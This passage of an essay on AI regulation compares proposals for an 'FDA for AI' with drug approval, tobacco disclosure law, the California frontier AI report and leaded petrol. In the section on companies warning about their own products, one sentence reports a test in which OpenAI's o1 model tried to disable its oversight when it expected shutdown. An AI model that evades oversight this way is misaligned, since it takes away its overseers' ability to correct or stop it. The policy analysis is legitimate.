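Officials also face pressure to approve drugs. In 1974, eleven FDA scientists complained that their superiors always backed them when they recommended a drug and often harassed them when they questioned one. A government investigation later found that senior officials had used improper methods to sideline reviewers they considered too hostile to drug companies. Patients can also make themselves visible. In 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters.

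Seidman adds that neglecting unidentifiable victims can also lead to too little protection. Governments will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but much less per life on making mines safer. In AI policy, the same bias could lead officials to ignore both people who would have benefited from a model if its release had not been delayed and people harmed by a released model in ways that are hard to trace.

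### How strict should a drug trial be?

A useless drug can pass a trial by luck, and the usual rule caps the chance of this at 2.5 per cent, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm overall. An earlier version under the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the details for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

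Their method adds up the harm from each kind of mistake, on a scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. They put the side effects of a useless drug at 0.07 per patient for every disease. The harm from rejecting a drug that works equals the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assume that half of the drugs in trials work, so the expected harm is:

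½ × (*N* × 0.07 × *α* + *n* × 0.07) + ½ × (*N* × *s* × *β* + *n* × *γ* × *N* × *s*)

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease, *s* is its severity, *α* is the chance that a useless drug passes and *β* is the chance that a working drug fails. The trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo or existing treatment to another *n*. The two terms that begin with *n* cover harm to patients who take a useless drug during the trial and harm to everyone who waits while a larger trial runs. *γ*, which is 0.00004, determines how much harm the wait adds. A stricter threshold lowers *α* but raises *β* unless the trial gets bigger.

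The table compares the usual threshold with the one that minimizes harm, using a hypothetical 100 useless and 100 working drugs for each cancer. Each drug is tested in a trial of the model's recommended size (1,027 patients per group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer). The last column is the number of useless drugs approved times 0.07, plus the number of working drugs rejected times the severity of the disease.

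| Cancer | Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 2.5% | 2.5 | 19.14 | 13.8 |
| Pancreatic | 27.86% | 27.86 | 1.24 | 2.8 |
| Prostate | 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Prostate | 1.22% | 1.22 | 1.83 | 0.18 |

For pancreatic cancer, the looser threshold approves about 25 more useless drugs but also about 18 more working ones, and rejecting a working drug does ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, approving a useless drug is slightly worse than rejecting a working one, so the best threshold is stricter than the usual one. The gain per patient from the stricter threshold is tiny, but prostate cancer has about 160 times as many patients as pancreatic cancer.

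In the model, the usual threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, including cirrhosis (where the best threshold would be 16.64 per cent), and too lenient for five, including diabetes (where it would be 1.32 per cent). In the 2019 version, the best threshold ranges from 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. FEE's commentary on the 2015 version is subtitled "The FDA is far too conservative", which describes only part of the result.

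The figure for pancreatic cancer also depends on the generous assumption that rejecting a working drug means losing a treatment that would have removed all the harm of the disease, although the trials are designed to detect quite a small effect. If the drug would have removed only a tenth of the harm, the same formula gives a best threshold of about 4 per cent, which is still looser than 2.5 per cent, but not dramatically so. The numbers are less convincing than the general principle that a regulator should accept weaker evidence when patients have little to lose by trying the product and much to lose by waiting.

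### The argument applied to AI

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* begins by citing estimates that American delays in approving beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year. It then argues that delaying a frontier model could do more damage than delaying a drug, because the delay would hold up uses in many fields at once, such as reading medical scans, developing medicines and finding security flaws. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to reach the market with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often stays current.

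The contrast exaggerates the likely delay, because most of those years go into discovering and testing the drug, and the FDA's review usually takes less than a year. But delay does matter more for short-lived products. A 30-day review would use up 7 to 10 per cent of a model's 10-to-15-month life, whereas a ten-month review would use up most or all of it. The harm also depends on what people can use in the meantime. A patient with an untreatable cancer has no substitute for a new drug, while most people waiting for a new AI model can keep using the previous one. Delay would be most harmful where only the new model can do a task, such as finding security flaws that older models miss.

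The right threshold is harder to set for AI than for drugs. Isakov and colleagues can calculate one because each drug treats a known disease. A general-purpose model isn't designed for a single disease, so no single severity applies. A regulator could use their reasoning for a narrow product, such as a program that detects pancreatic tumours, and demand less evidence for it than for a program that writes routine letters to patients. Nobody has a reliable equivalent of the 0.07 for a frontier model.

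Another objection is that requiring approval protects large companies from competition. Big firms can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers often cannot. There is some support for this in Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, which found that as regulation made drug development costlier and riskier, innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms. A rule limited to frontier models would exclude fewer small firms than drug approval does, since few can afford to train such models anyway, but it could still hurt small firms that modify published models.

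The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about political misuse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) warns that an administration could use approval to punish companies it dislikes. He thinks the risk is especially high for AI because the models produce speech, so an official who can block a model has some power over what people read and write. Quick reviews would weaken the objection from cost but not this one, because an official can threaten a company with a 30-day review as well as with a ten-month one.

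Some people in the industry want a regulator but would not model it on the FDA. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers one based on aviation regulation, which is also the main model for Salvador's plan. Semafor compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, when flying was dangerous and regulators needed decades of experience to make it safe, but acknowledges that such slow learning would not satisfy people who fear losing control of AI.

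### What approval gives in return

Critics of drug lag count the medicines that approval delays, but approval also makes the medicines that pass easier to trust. Without it, patients rely on doctors to choose their drugs, and doctors rely largely on manufacturers for information. Seidman cites evidence from the 1970s that companies made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards for the same drugs in Latin America, where rules were looser, than in the United States.

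The 1962 law also required the FDA to check whether drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. By 1984 the agency had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. This seems to conflict with Peltzman's finding that patients had wasted little money on useless drugs, although the ineffective products may not have sold well. The FDA's findings also suggest that doctors can keep prescribing a useless drug for years, because many patients get better anyway and their recovery is attributed to the drug. Businesses that buy AI tools may have similar trouble judging them if they cannot tell what would have happened without them.

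Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that independent testing would encourage people to use AI, and cites a global survey in which 54 per cent of respondents were wary of it. The survey does not show that government approval would reassure them. People trust approved medicines partly because the FDA has been refusing bad ones for decades, and a new AI regulator would have no such record.

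Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, attributes the FDA's legitimacy to its procedures. Congress created it, the public can comment on its proposed rules, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and it publishes its evaluations. These procedures also partly answer the Cato Institute's worry, because an official who must publish reasons and defend them in court has less room to punish a company for its politics.

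### The dispute in Washington in 2026

On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to give the government access to new AI models before their release. The next day the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Around the same time National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said on Fox Business that companies might release advanced models only after the models had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". White House chief of staff Susie Wiles soon played down his remark.

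President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but withdrew it about an hour before the ceremony, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead in AI. According to Görgen, who draws on press reports, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening. The leaked draft was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. It asked companies to give the government access to certain models for 90 days before launch, but participation was voluntary, and a clause ruled out using the order to create a licensing requirement.

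The phone calls are a reason to doubt that an AI regulator would face the same incentives as the FDA in the 1970s. The critics expect officials to delay too much because nobody speaks for the people who are waiting, but here some of the country's most powerful businessmen could reach the president directly to argue against a review. Drug companies lobby too, but they could not stop Congress from passing the 1962 law.

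In early June Trump signed a revised order. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that companies could give national security agencies early access to their models, and that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch.

When Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not comply without shutting the models down, and kept them offline for weeks. Londoño writes that the company said it had tested the models with officials and received assurances that they were safe, and that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no published expert report. Fable was back in public use by mid-July, with new restrictions on what it could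 do.

On 3 July Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports his argument that making companies hire lawyers before they can release a model would put "sand in the gears" of progress. According to the article, the government had just made Anthropic pull a model and had paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

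The evidence suggests that government review delayed at least one release, though not through any formal power in the June order. Londoño says that OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 to satisfy a reported White House request. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had reason to take the request seriously while Anthropic's models were offline. Anthropic had no such choice, because the government used export controls on models that people were already using. Nobody has published enough evidence to show whether either intervention prevented harm.

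Londoño, a critic of the FDA, opposes an equivalent for AI, but he considers the informal approval process under the June order worse in some ways. An approval law passed by Congress would limit what officials could demand, require them to give reasons and let companies appeal. Under the order, companies had no public standard to meet, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Londoño wants Congress to write a narrow law that covers only significant risks.

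On 3 August the administration finished a framework for testing AI models but did not publish it. Wang reported that the government had not disclosed which tests it would use or when companies would begin using the framework (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Semafor reported that the framework asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and remarked that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. It also suggested, more charitably, that the government mainly wants early warning of what new models can do and has good reason to keep some cyber capabilities private.

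On 9 September, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups on the left and right were calling for the government to release the text of its voluntary framework. Large companies had read it, but the government had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The objection that regulation favors incumbents applies to this voluntary scheme too, because small developers cannot prepare for tests they have not seen.

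In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at the federal testing centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. The centre had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, noted concerns about the centre's independence. Informal control by the White House would facilitate the political misuse that the Cato Institute fears.

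On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed the voluntary accord of 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the agreed deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for checking that its models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of these commitments requires a company to get government permission before releasing a model.

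## Tobacco: what companies knew and what the law required

Cigarettes never had to pass a safety review like the one that kept thalidomide off the American market. Tens of millions of Americans already smoked when doctors linked cigarettes to lung cancer, and the companies publicly denied the link for decades while their own staff accepted it. Writers on AI mostly use this history to argue that companies should have to disclose what they know about their products. A weak labelling law passed in 1965 is also relevant to whether federal AI law should preempt state law.

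In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer. Such studies compare the pasts of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls). Among the London hospital patients Doll and Hill interviewed, 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other illnesses. The odds that a man smoked were 14 times as high among the cases (647 to 2, against 622 to 27). Nearly every man in both groups smoked, so a doctor who saw only the cancer patients could easily have missed the pattern.

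A study like this cannot prove on its own that smoking causes cancer. Patients may misremember how much they smoked, and something else might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Researchers therefore began recording the habits of healthy people and waiting to see who died. In 1954 one such study, by the American Cancer Society, found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. By 1957 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, was calling heavy smoking one of the causes of lung cancer, according to *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*. His successor's report of January 1964 made this the government's formal conclusion.

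### How the companies produced doubt

On 4 January 1954 the main American cigarette companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they did not believe their products injured health and that people's health mattered more to them than any other part of their business, and they promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the plan to John Hill, who headed a public relations firm and persuaded the chief executives that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it.

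In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies and found that they tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, which he called an addictive drug. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in another memo, "Doubt is our product".

Tobacco companies rarely needed anyone to falsify data because they could influence research through selective funding, which *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes. A company funds honest scientists whose work already suits its interests. Those scientists then publish more, win promotion and train students, and their views gain influence in the field. The tobacco companies also paid for research into other causes of lung cancer, such as asbestos. Much of that work was sound and even important,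 but it drew attention away from cigarettes.

A company can also mislead people by choosing which honest results to pass on. Suppose, with invented figures, that scientists run twenty small studies of a real hazard and that each has a 30 per cent chance of missing it by chance alone. About fourteen will find the hazard and six will not. A legislator who reads ten of them at random will see, on average, seven that find it and three that don't. If a company then sends him all the studies that found nothing, he will have seen seven that found the hazard and six that didn't, and he may reasonably think the question is open.

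*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) tests this kind of strategy with a computer model in which simulated scientists share results, policymakers listen to them, and a propagandist tries to mislead the policymakers. It concludes that the strategy can, in principle, be very effective, but acknowledges that the effect of propaganda in the real case is hard to separate from other reasons for delay. Smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money.

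Other organizations often presented the industry's case for it. British American Tobacco secretly wrote reports against advertising bans that the International Advertising Association published in the 1980s. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* shows from company files that J. J. Boddewyn, the professor named as their author or editor, did not mention his ties to the industry in the 1983 and 1986 reports. The research committee's associate scientific director came from the sugar industry, which had set up its own research foundation in 1943, although later accounts often credit the tobacco industry with inventing such methods.

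Governments sometimes let the companies take part in government research. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute invited them to join a working group on less hazardous cigarettes. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the institute assumed that manufacturers wanted a safer product and knew things about cigarettes that it did not. A federal judge later found that the companies had used their seats to track the government's plans and obstruct its animal tests. The institute's reasoning was defensible, and officials who need AI companies' help to test frontier models are in much the same position.

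### The label law of 1965

The Surgeon General's 1964 report convinced 70 to 80 per cent of Americans that smoking was dangerous, according to a history in TIME. The Federal Trade Commission moved against cigarette marketing, and twenty states took up measures on cigarette promotion. The industry concluded that it could not avoid all regulation and turned to Congress, where it had the most allies.

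Popova, Massey and Giordano (2024) recount in *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* that the first proposed warnings named cancer, heart disease and death. Under pressure from the companies, Congress settled on "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", printed on the side of the pack. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act also barred state and local governments from requiring any other health warning on packs, such as the skull and crossbones that South Dakota legislators had considered requiring. Michael Pertschuk, a Senate aide who had helped to pass the Act, later called it "a sorry piece of tobacco knavery".

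Cigarette sales reached a record in 1966, and the Federal Trade Commission reported virtually no evidence that the warning had affected them. The warning did help the companies when smokers sued, because they could point to the pack and argue that the plaintiff had known the risk and accepted it. A second law, which Congress passed in 1969 and the president signed in 1970, helped them further. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that this law, though not the original one, blocked some lawsuits over inadequate warnings, but that smokers could still sue for fraud.

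The 1969 law is better known for taking cigarette advertisements off television and radio. The "fairness doctrine" then required broadcasters to air both sides of a controversy, so cigarette advertising entitled health groups to free airtime to reply. The replies worked so well that the companies wanted to stop broadcasting advertisements, but none could risk stopping alone, and an agreement among them might have broken antitrust law. A statutory ban solved this problem by making them all stop. TIME cites an economist's finding that smoking fell by 7.2 per cent in the three years before the ban and rose by 4.5 per cent in the three years after. Other things changed in those years too, but the timing fits the view that the replies had mattered more than the advertisements.

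Makers of smokeless tobacco struck a similar bargain in 1986. According to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, they and the cigarette companies wanted to avoid any mention of addiction, and health groups agreed to leave it out. The table lists what each side got from the main federal laws.

| Law | What health groups gained | What companies gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1965, cigarettes | A mild warning on packs | A bar on stronger state and local labels, and an argument to use in court |
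| 1969, cigarettes | A firmer warning and no broadcast advertising | An end to the free replies, and a bar on state advertising rules based on health |
| 1986, smokeless tobacco | Warnings about mouth cancer, gum disease and tooth loss | No addiction warning, and a bar on different state labels |
| 2009, all tobacco | FDA power over ingredients and marketing, and more state control of advertising | No ban on cigarettes, exemptions for products already on sale, and a bar on state product standards |

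The ban on state labels probably did limited harm. Most Americans already believed that smoking was dangerous, and TIME credits the later fall in smoking to taxes, lawsuits and public campaigns rather than to labels. The Act left states free to tax cigarettes and to ban smoking indoors, and many eventually did both. Popova and colleagues find that large picture warnings on plain packs do change behaviour, but no country required pictures until 1985, and a slightly sterner text warning in South Dakota would probably have achieved much less. The more serious harm was in advertising, which states could do little about for forty years, and in the courts.

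### The documents and the law of 2009

In 1994 a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files, and researchers began publishing their findings from them the next year. Mississippi also sued the industry in 1994, using a new argument that the companies should repay what the state had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to take the risk, was much weaker against a state, which had made no such choice. Other states followed, and in 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years, according to Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco*. The companies also agreed to limit marketing aimed at young people and to close three bodies, including the 1954 research committee, which had since been renamed. Settlements that year also opened millions of pages of internal files to the public.

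In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had violated the law against racketeering and ordered them to publish corrections. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2009 and described the industry's statements as "deceits perpetrated with knowledge of their falsity". The corrections first appeared on prime-time television and in newspapers in November 2017.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. The agency can order companies to cut the nicotine in cigarettes, though not to zero. New tobacco products generally need its approval, even if they might be less harmful than existing ones. But products that were on the market by February 2007, including the cigarettes that had killed millions of people, are exempt from this review.

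Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the Act. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) quotes a 1998 paper in which the company explained that "reasonable" FDA authority would let adults go on accepting the risks of smoking and make the government responsible for informing them. The three feared that tobacco companies would use the FDA's name to restore their reputation. They were critics of the industry, and Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case, but the company's paper supports their account of its motives.

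These dates affect what AI policy can learn from tobacco. Before 1964, secrecy and manufactured doubt plausibly slowed both the public and the government. After 1964, the government's position was clear and most Americans accepted it, yet federal law changed little for decades. A duty to disclose internal research might have shortened the delay before 1964. It would have done less about the later delay, which had more to do with money, votes and habit, although the released files did help the states and the Justice Department win in court.

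### One national rule for AI

The 1965 law set a weak national requirement and banned stronger local ones. The FRONTIER Act would also restrict the states, which raises the question of what the public would get in exchange. So far the main federal alternative is the voluntary White House accord.

There are serious arguments for a single national rule. Satisfying fifty states with one model would be hardest for small firms. Most of the possible harms cross state lines, so a strict law in one state does not protect anyone from a developer in a lax one. Federal agencies also know more than any state about threats such as biological weapons. Tobacco control provides a supporting example. *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions* cites the 1990 federal ban on smoking on nearly all domestic flights, which replaced a mixture of state restrictions. Glantz and colleagues, who otherwise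 oppose federal compromises on tobacco, call the airline laws an unequivocal success.

Congress overrode state rules in both cases, but the ban on smoking on flights was at least as strict as the state rules it replaced. The history of fire-safe cigarettes, which go out if a smoker drops them, also suggests that state rules need not produce a patchwork. The industry blocked federal action on them for years. New York then required them from 2004, the other states copied its standard, and companies changed what they sold across the country. AI laws cover more than a single product test, so states might not agree as easily. A federal law could limit the risk of a patchwork by setting a minimum, as the Safe Drinking Water Act does, and letting states exceed it only in specified ways.

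A federal AI law could also repeat the second fault of the 1965 Act by giving companies a defence. If Congress required a brief general warning about AI, a company might argue after an accident that it had told its customers what the law required. Legislators can prevent this by stating that compliance does not protect a company from lawsuits.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators rushing to protect the public from new technology may let the industry shape the rules, because the industry understands the technology and they do not. The label law fits this warning quite well, since Congress passed it within eighteen months of the Surgeon General's report.

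### The California report

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. He said AI rules should rest on empirical evidence, and asked three scholars to advise him. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), uses tobacco as one of its main historical cases. It contains some slips, such as naming Doll's co-author as "Bradford". It also attributes more lost progress to the weak label than the evidence supports, though its main use of the case does not depend on the label.

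They draw three recommendations from tobacco and from a parallel history of oil companies' climate research:

- **Disclosure.** Companies know the most about their models, so they should publish their risk assessments and safety practices. In 2024 an index of transparency gave the major developers an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects in use.
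- **Outside assessment.** Cigarette companies distorted evidence that was already public, so someone independent has to check what AI companies publish. Many companies' terms of service forbid the testing this would take, and the report suggests legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith.
- **Whistleblower protection.** Existing laws mostly protect employees who report a crime. A company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law, so the report suggests that protection should cover some lawful but dangerous conduct.

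Bommasani and colleagues state that they do not claim AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. They also note that a person can reduce the risk from cigarettes by not smoking, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. This difference strengthens the case for regulation, because the "assumed risk" defence fails for people who never used the product.

They also expect openness to benefit the companies, because a developer that publishes verified safety information should face fewer lawsuits. Similar protection was part of the harm in the tobacco case, where cigarette makers gained a legal argument by disclosing one vague sentence while keeping their own findings private. Legal protection can avoid this problem if it depends on what the company disclosed. A developer that had published its actual test results and let outsiders check them would have a much better claim to leniency.

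More than sixty people and groups commented on the draft. Some objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testers, which the tobacco and oil companies did not. Others complained that the draft's cases did not include failures of policy. Critics also pointed out that outside assessment is an immature field with no agreed standards, so a bad audit might falsely reassure people. Some doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI at all. The final version summarizes these criticisms but disagrees with many of them.

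California enacted part of this advice in September 2025 as SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no other rule. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this provision responds most directly to the tobacco companies' conduct. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A company must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to let them check whether its published claims are true.

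### When more evidence is a reason to wait

In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) prints his words beside a 1990 argument against acting on climate change and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invites readers to guess which is which. The paper argues that calls for more evidence have often served to delay regulation. It also argues that the evidence on AI is biased, because companies choose what to publish, researchers study what is easy to measure, and unprecedented disasters leave no data until they happen.

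The close resemblance between the quotations proves little, because people who want sound policy would also ask for evidence in much the same words. The doctor spoke a year after the government had reviewed the research on smoking and reached a conclusion. By contrast, when the members of Congress wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, no such event had occurred. The case against the tobacco companies rested on documents showing that they did not believe the doubts they expressed. Casper and colleagues have no such documents about the letter's signatories, and they warn against judging all supporters of evidence-based policy alike.

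In their more useful argument, they distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They argue that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI institute.

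Companies may not record dangers unless the law makes them. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about writing a danger down because the record could later turn up in court, as the cigarette companies' files most famously did. A disclosure law that covers only existing documents would therefore reward a company for never investigating. Requiring every developer to assess the dangers and keep the results removes that advantage.

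Casper and colleagues think process rules have little downside, usually some extra paperwork. The cigarette label is a counterexample, because it was a process rule by their definition and cheap to follow, but it still did damage through the provisions Congress attached to it. None of their fifteen proposals includes preemption or legal immunity, but legislators could add either one during negotiations, as they did in 1965.

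The paper also criticizes *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that asked for strong evidence before highly committal rules, for not disclosing the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, with Li as one of its three leaders. The report lists only Stanford as their affiliation. They should have declared their interests. The report still asked for more scrutiny of AI companies than they faced at the time, and it cites Casper and colleagues in support of policies that generate evidence, so the two sides ended up closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

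Company money reaches AI research. A 2020 study that compared large technology firms with tobacco companies found that most computer science professors at four leading universities had at some point taken funding from those firms or worked for them. There is less evidence that the firms are flooding regulators with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They conclude that the comments alone give little support to the idea that companies control regulators through information. The study did not examine who funded the cited research, and it could not cover private contacts such as the calls to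 President Trump before he withdrew his AI order in May.

### The comparison with Meta

Khan prefers a more recent parallel to tobacco. From about 2018, she writes, Meta set up its own oversight schemes, which seemed designed mainly to keep the government away, and jury trials have since revealed that it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She concludes that AI companies should not police themselves either.

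Khan names neither the trials nor the evidence in her article. Documents shown at a trial can reveal what a company's staff knew, but a verdict settles only the questions that the judge put to the jury, which may concern negligent design or unfair business practices rather than concealment. Kessler's ruling against the cigarette companies contained detailed findings on concealment, and the Meta trials would need similar findings to support the comparison as strongly as Khan suggests.

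Independent evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, released internal research in which staff had written that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems. Even on Meta's reading, its researchers had found a possible harm that the company had not disclosed, and the public learned of it from a former employee rather than from any of the company's oversight schemes.

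Tobacco supports Khan's general point better. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that cigarette companies knew their voluntary agreements with governments did not work. The companies promoted the agreements to head off binding rules and gain access to officials. This is a reason to judge the White House accord by what the six companies' outside auditors are allowed to see and publish, though it does not show that those companies have the same purpose.

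### Companies that warn about their own products

The most obvious difference from tobacco is that AI executives say in public that their products could be catastrophic, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic has done repeatedly. In 2024 current and former employees of several AI companies signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. AI companies also publish unflattering results about their own models, while no cigarette company of the 1950s published anything comparable about its own brands. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable its oversight 5 per cent of the time in a test that led it to expect a shutdown.

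On a charitable reading, the warnings are candid. They invite regulation, alarm customers and give future plaintiffs statements to quote. Many of the people who make them held the same views before they had a product to sell.

Critics with very different politics read the warnings as an attempt to shape the rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thinks the company exaggerates the danger to get laws that burden start-ups. Michael Hiltzik, who wrote the Los Angeles Times column that cites black lung, suspects instead that the companies want weak rules. He notes that OpenAI wants the main regulator to be the federal AI testing centre, which works with a consortium that includes nearly every AI company. He compares this with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency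 executive, who in 2022 asked Congress to put an overworked agency in charge of crypto instead of a more aggressive one. Khan thinks the warnings may panic Washington into giving the companies control.

SB 53, which Anthropic supported, does not fit Sacks's version well. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely spares the start-ups he wants to protect. Khan writes that Amodei has proposed letting the companies police themselves, with an antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. She leaves out that the aviation-style regulation Amodei favours would be binding, as Hiltzik's column reports. Hiltzik's argument is stronger on the White House accord, which the same executives signed and which does not mention government oversight.

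A company can admit that its product is dangerous and still seek rules that suit it. By 2000 Philip Morris had conceded on its website that smoking causes cancer, and it was soon lobbying for the FDA law that its rivals opposed. But it conceded this after the courts had opened its files, whereas AI executives began warning about AI before anyone could force them to, which is some evidence that they are sincere. Even executives who truly fear AI may favour rules that keep their own company ahead, because they think it is the safest one to build AI.

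Regulators don't need to establish a company's motives, which is hard to do without internal documents. They can compare what companies volunteer with what they leave out. AI developers have published a good deal about what their models might do in the future or in a laboratory. The transparency index found them least forthcoming about how people use their models and what happens as a result. Figures on harm to users would be more awkward for a company than a warning about human extinction, because they could support a lawsuit now. Cigarette companies also kept quiet about harm to their existing customers, so a disclosure law modeled on the tobacco case should require figures on harm to users first.

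## Leaded petrol, asbestos and PFAS: who must prove harm

Unlike smokers, who knew they were smoking, most people could not tell how much lead they breathed in from car exhaust, whether a school's walls contained asbestos, or whether the industrial chemicals known as PFAS had reached their tap water. American companies could generally sell these materials until someone else proved them dangerous, and nobody could do that quickly because the harm took years or decades to appear. Writers on AI cite these materials as examples of useful products that spread almost everywhere before the public understood their effects.

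### Leaded petrol reaches the market

Car engines of the 1920s "knocked" when fuel ignited at the wrong moment, which wasted power. Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented this, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz's history *A 'Gift of God'?* describes a letter of October 1922 in which a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. A director there opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on industry data. Midgley told the Surgeon General, the Service's head, that the company had no experimental data, but he still expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

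General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the danger. In August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, obtained the right to approve the Bureau's papers before publication. That October, tetraethyl lead killed five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, and severely poisoned 35 others, many of whom hallucinated. It had also killed at least six men at two other plants, according to Rosner and Markowitz. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* counts at least twelve deaths at those plants and seven at Bayway. The day after the fifth Bayway worker died, the Bureau released preliminary findings that the public was in no danger. New York City, Philadelphia and several states still banned leaded petrol.

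### Kehoe's rule

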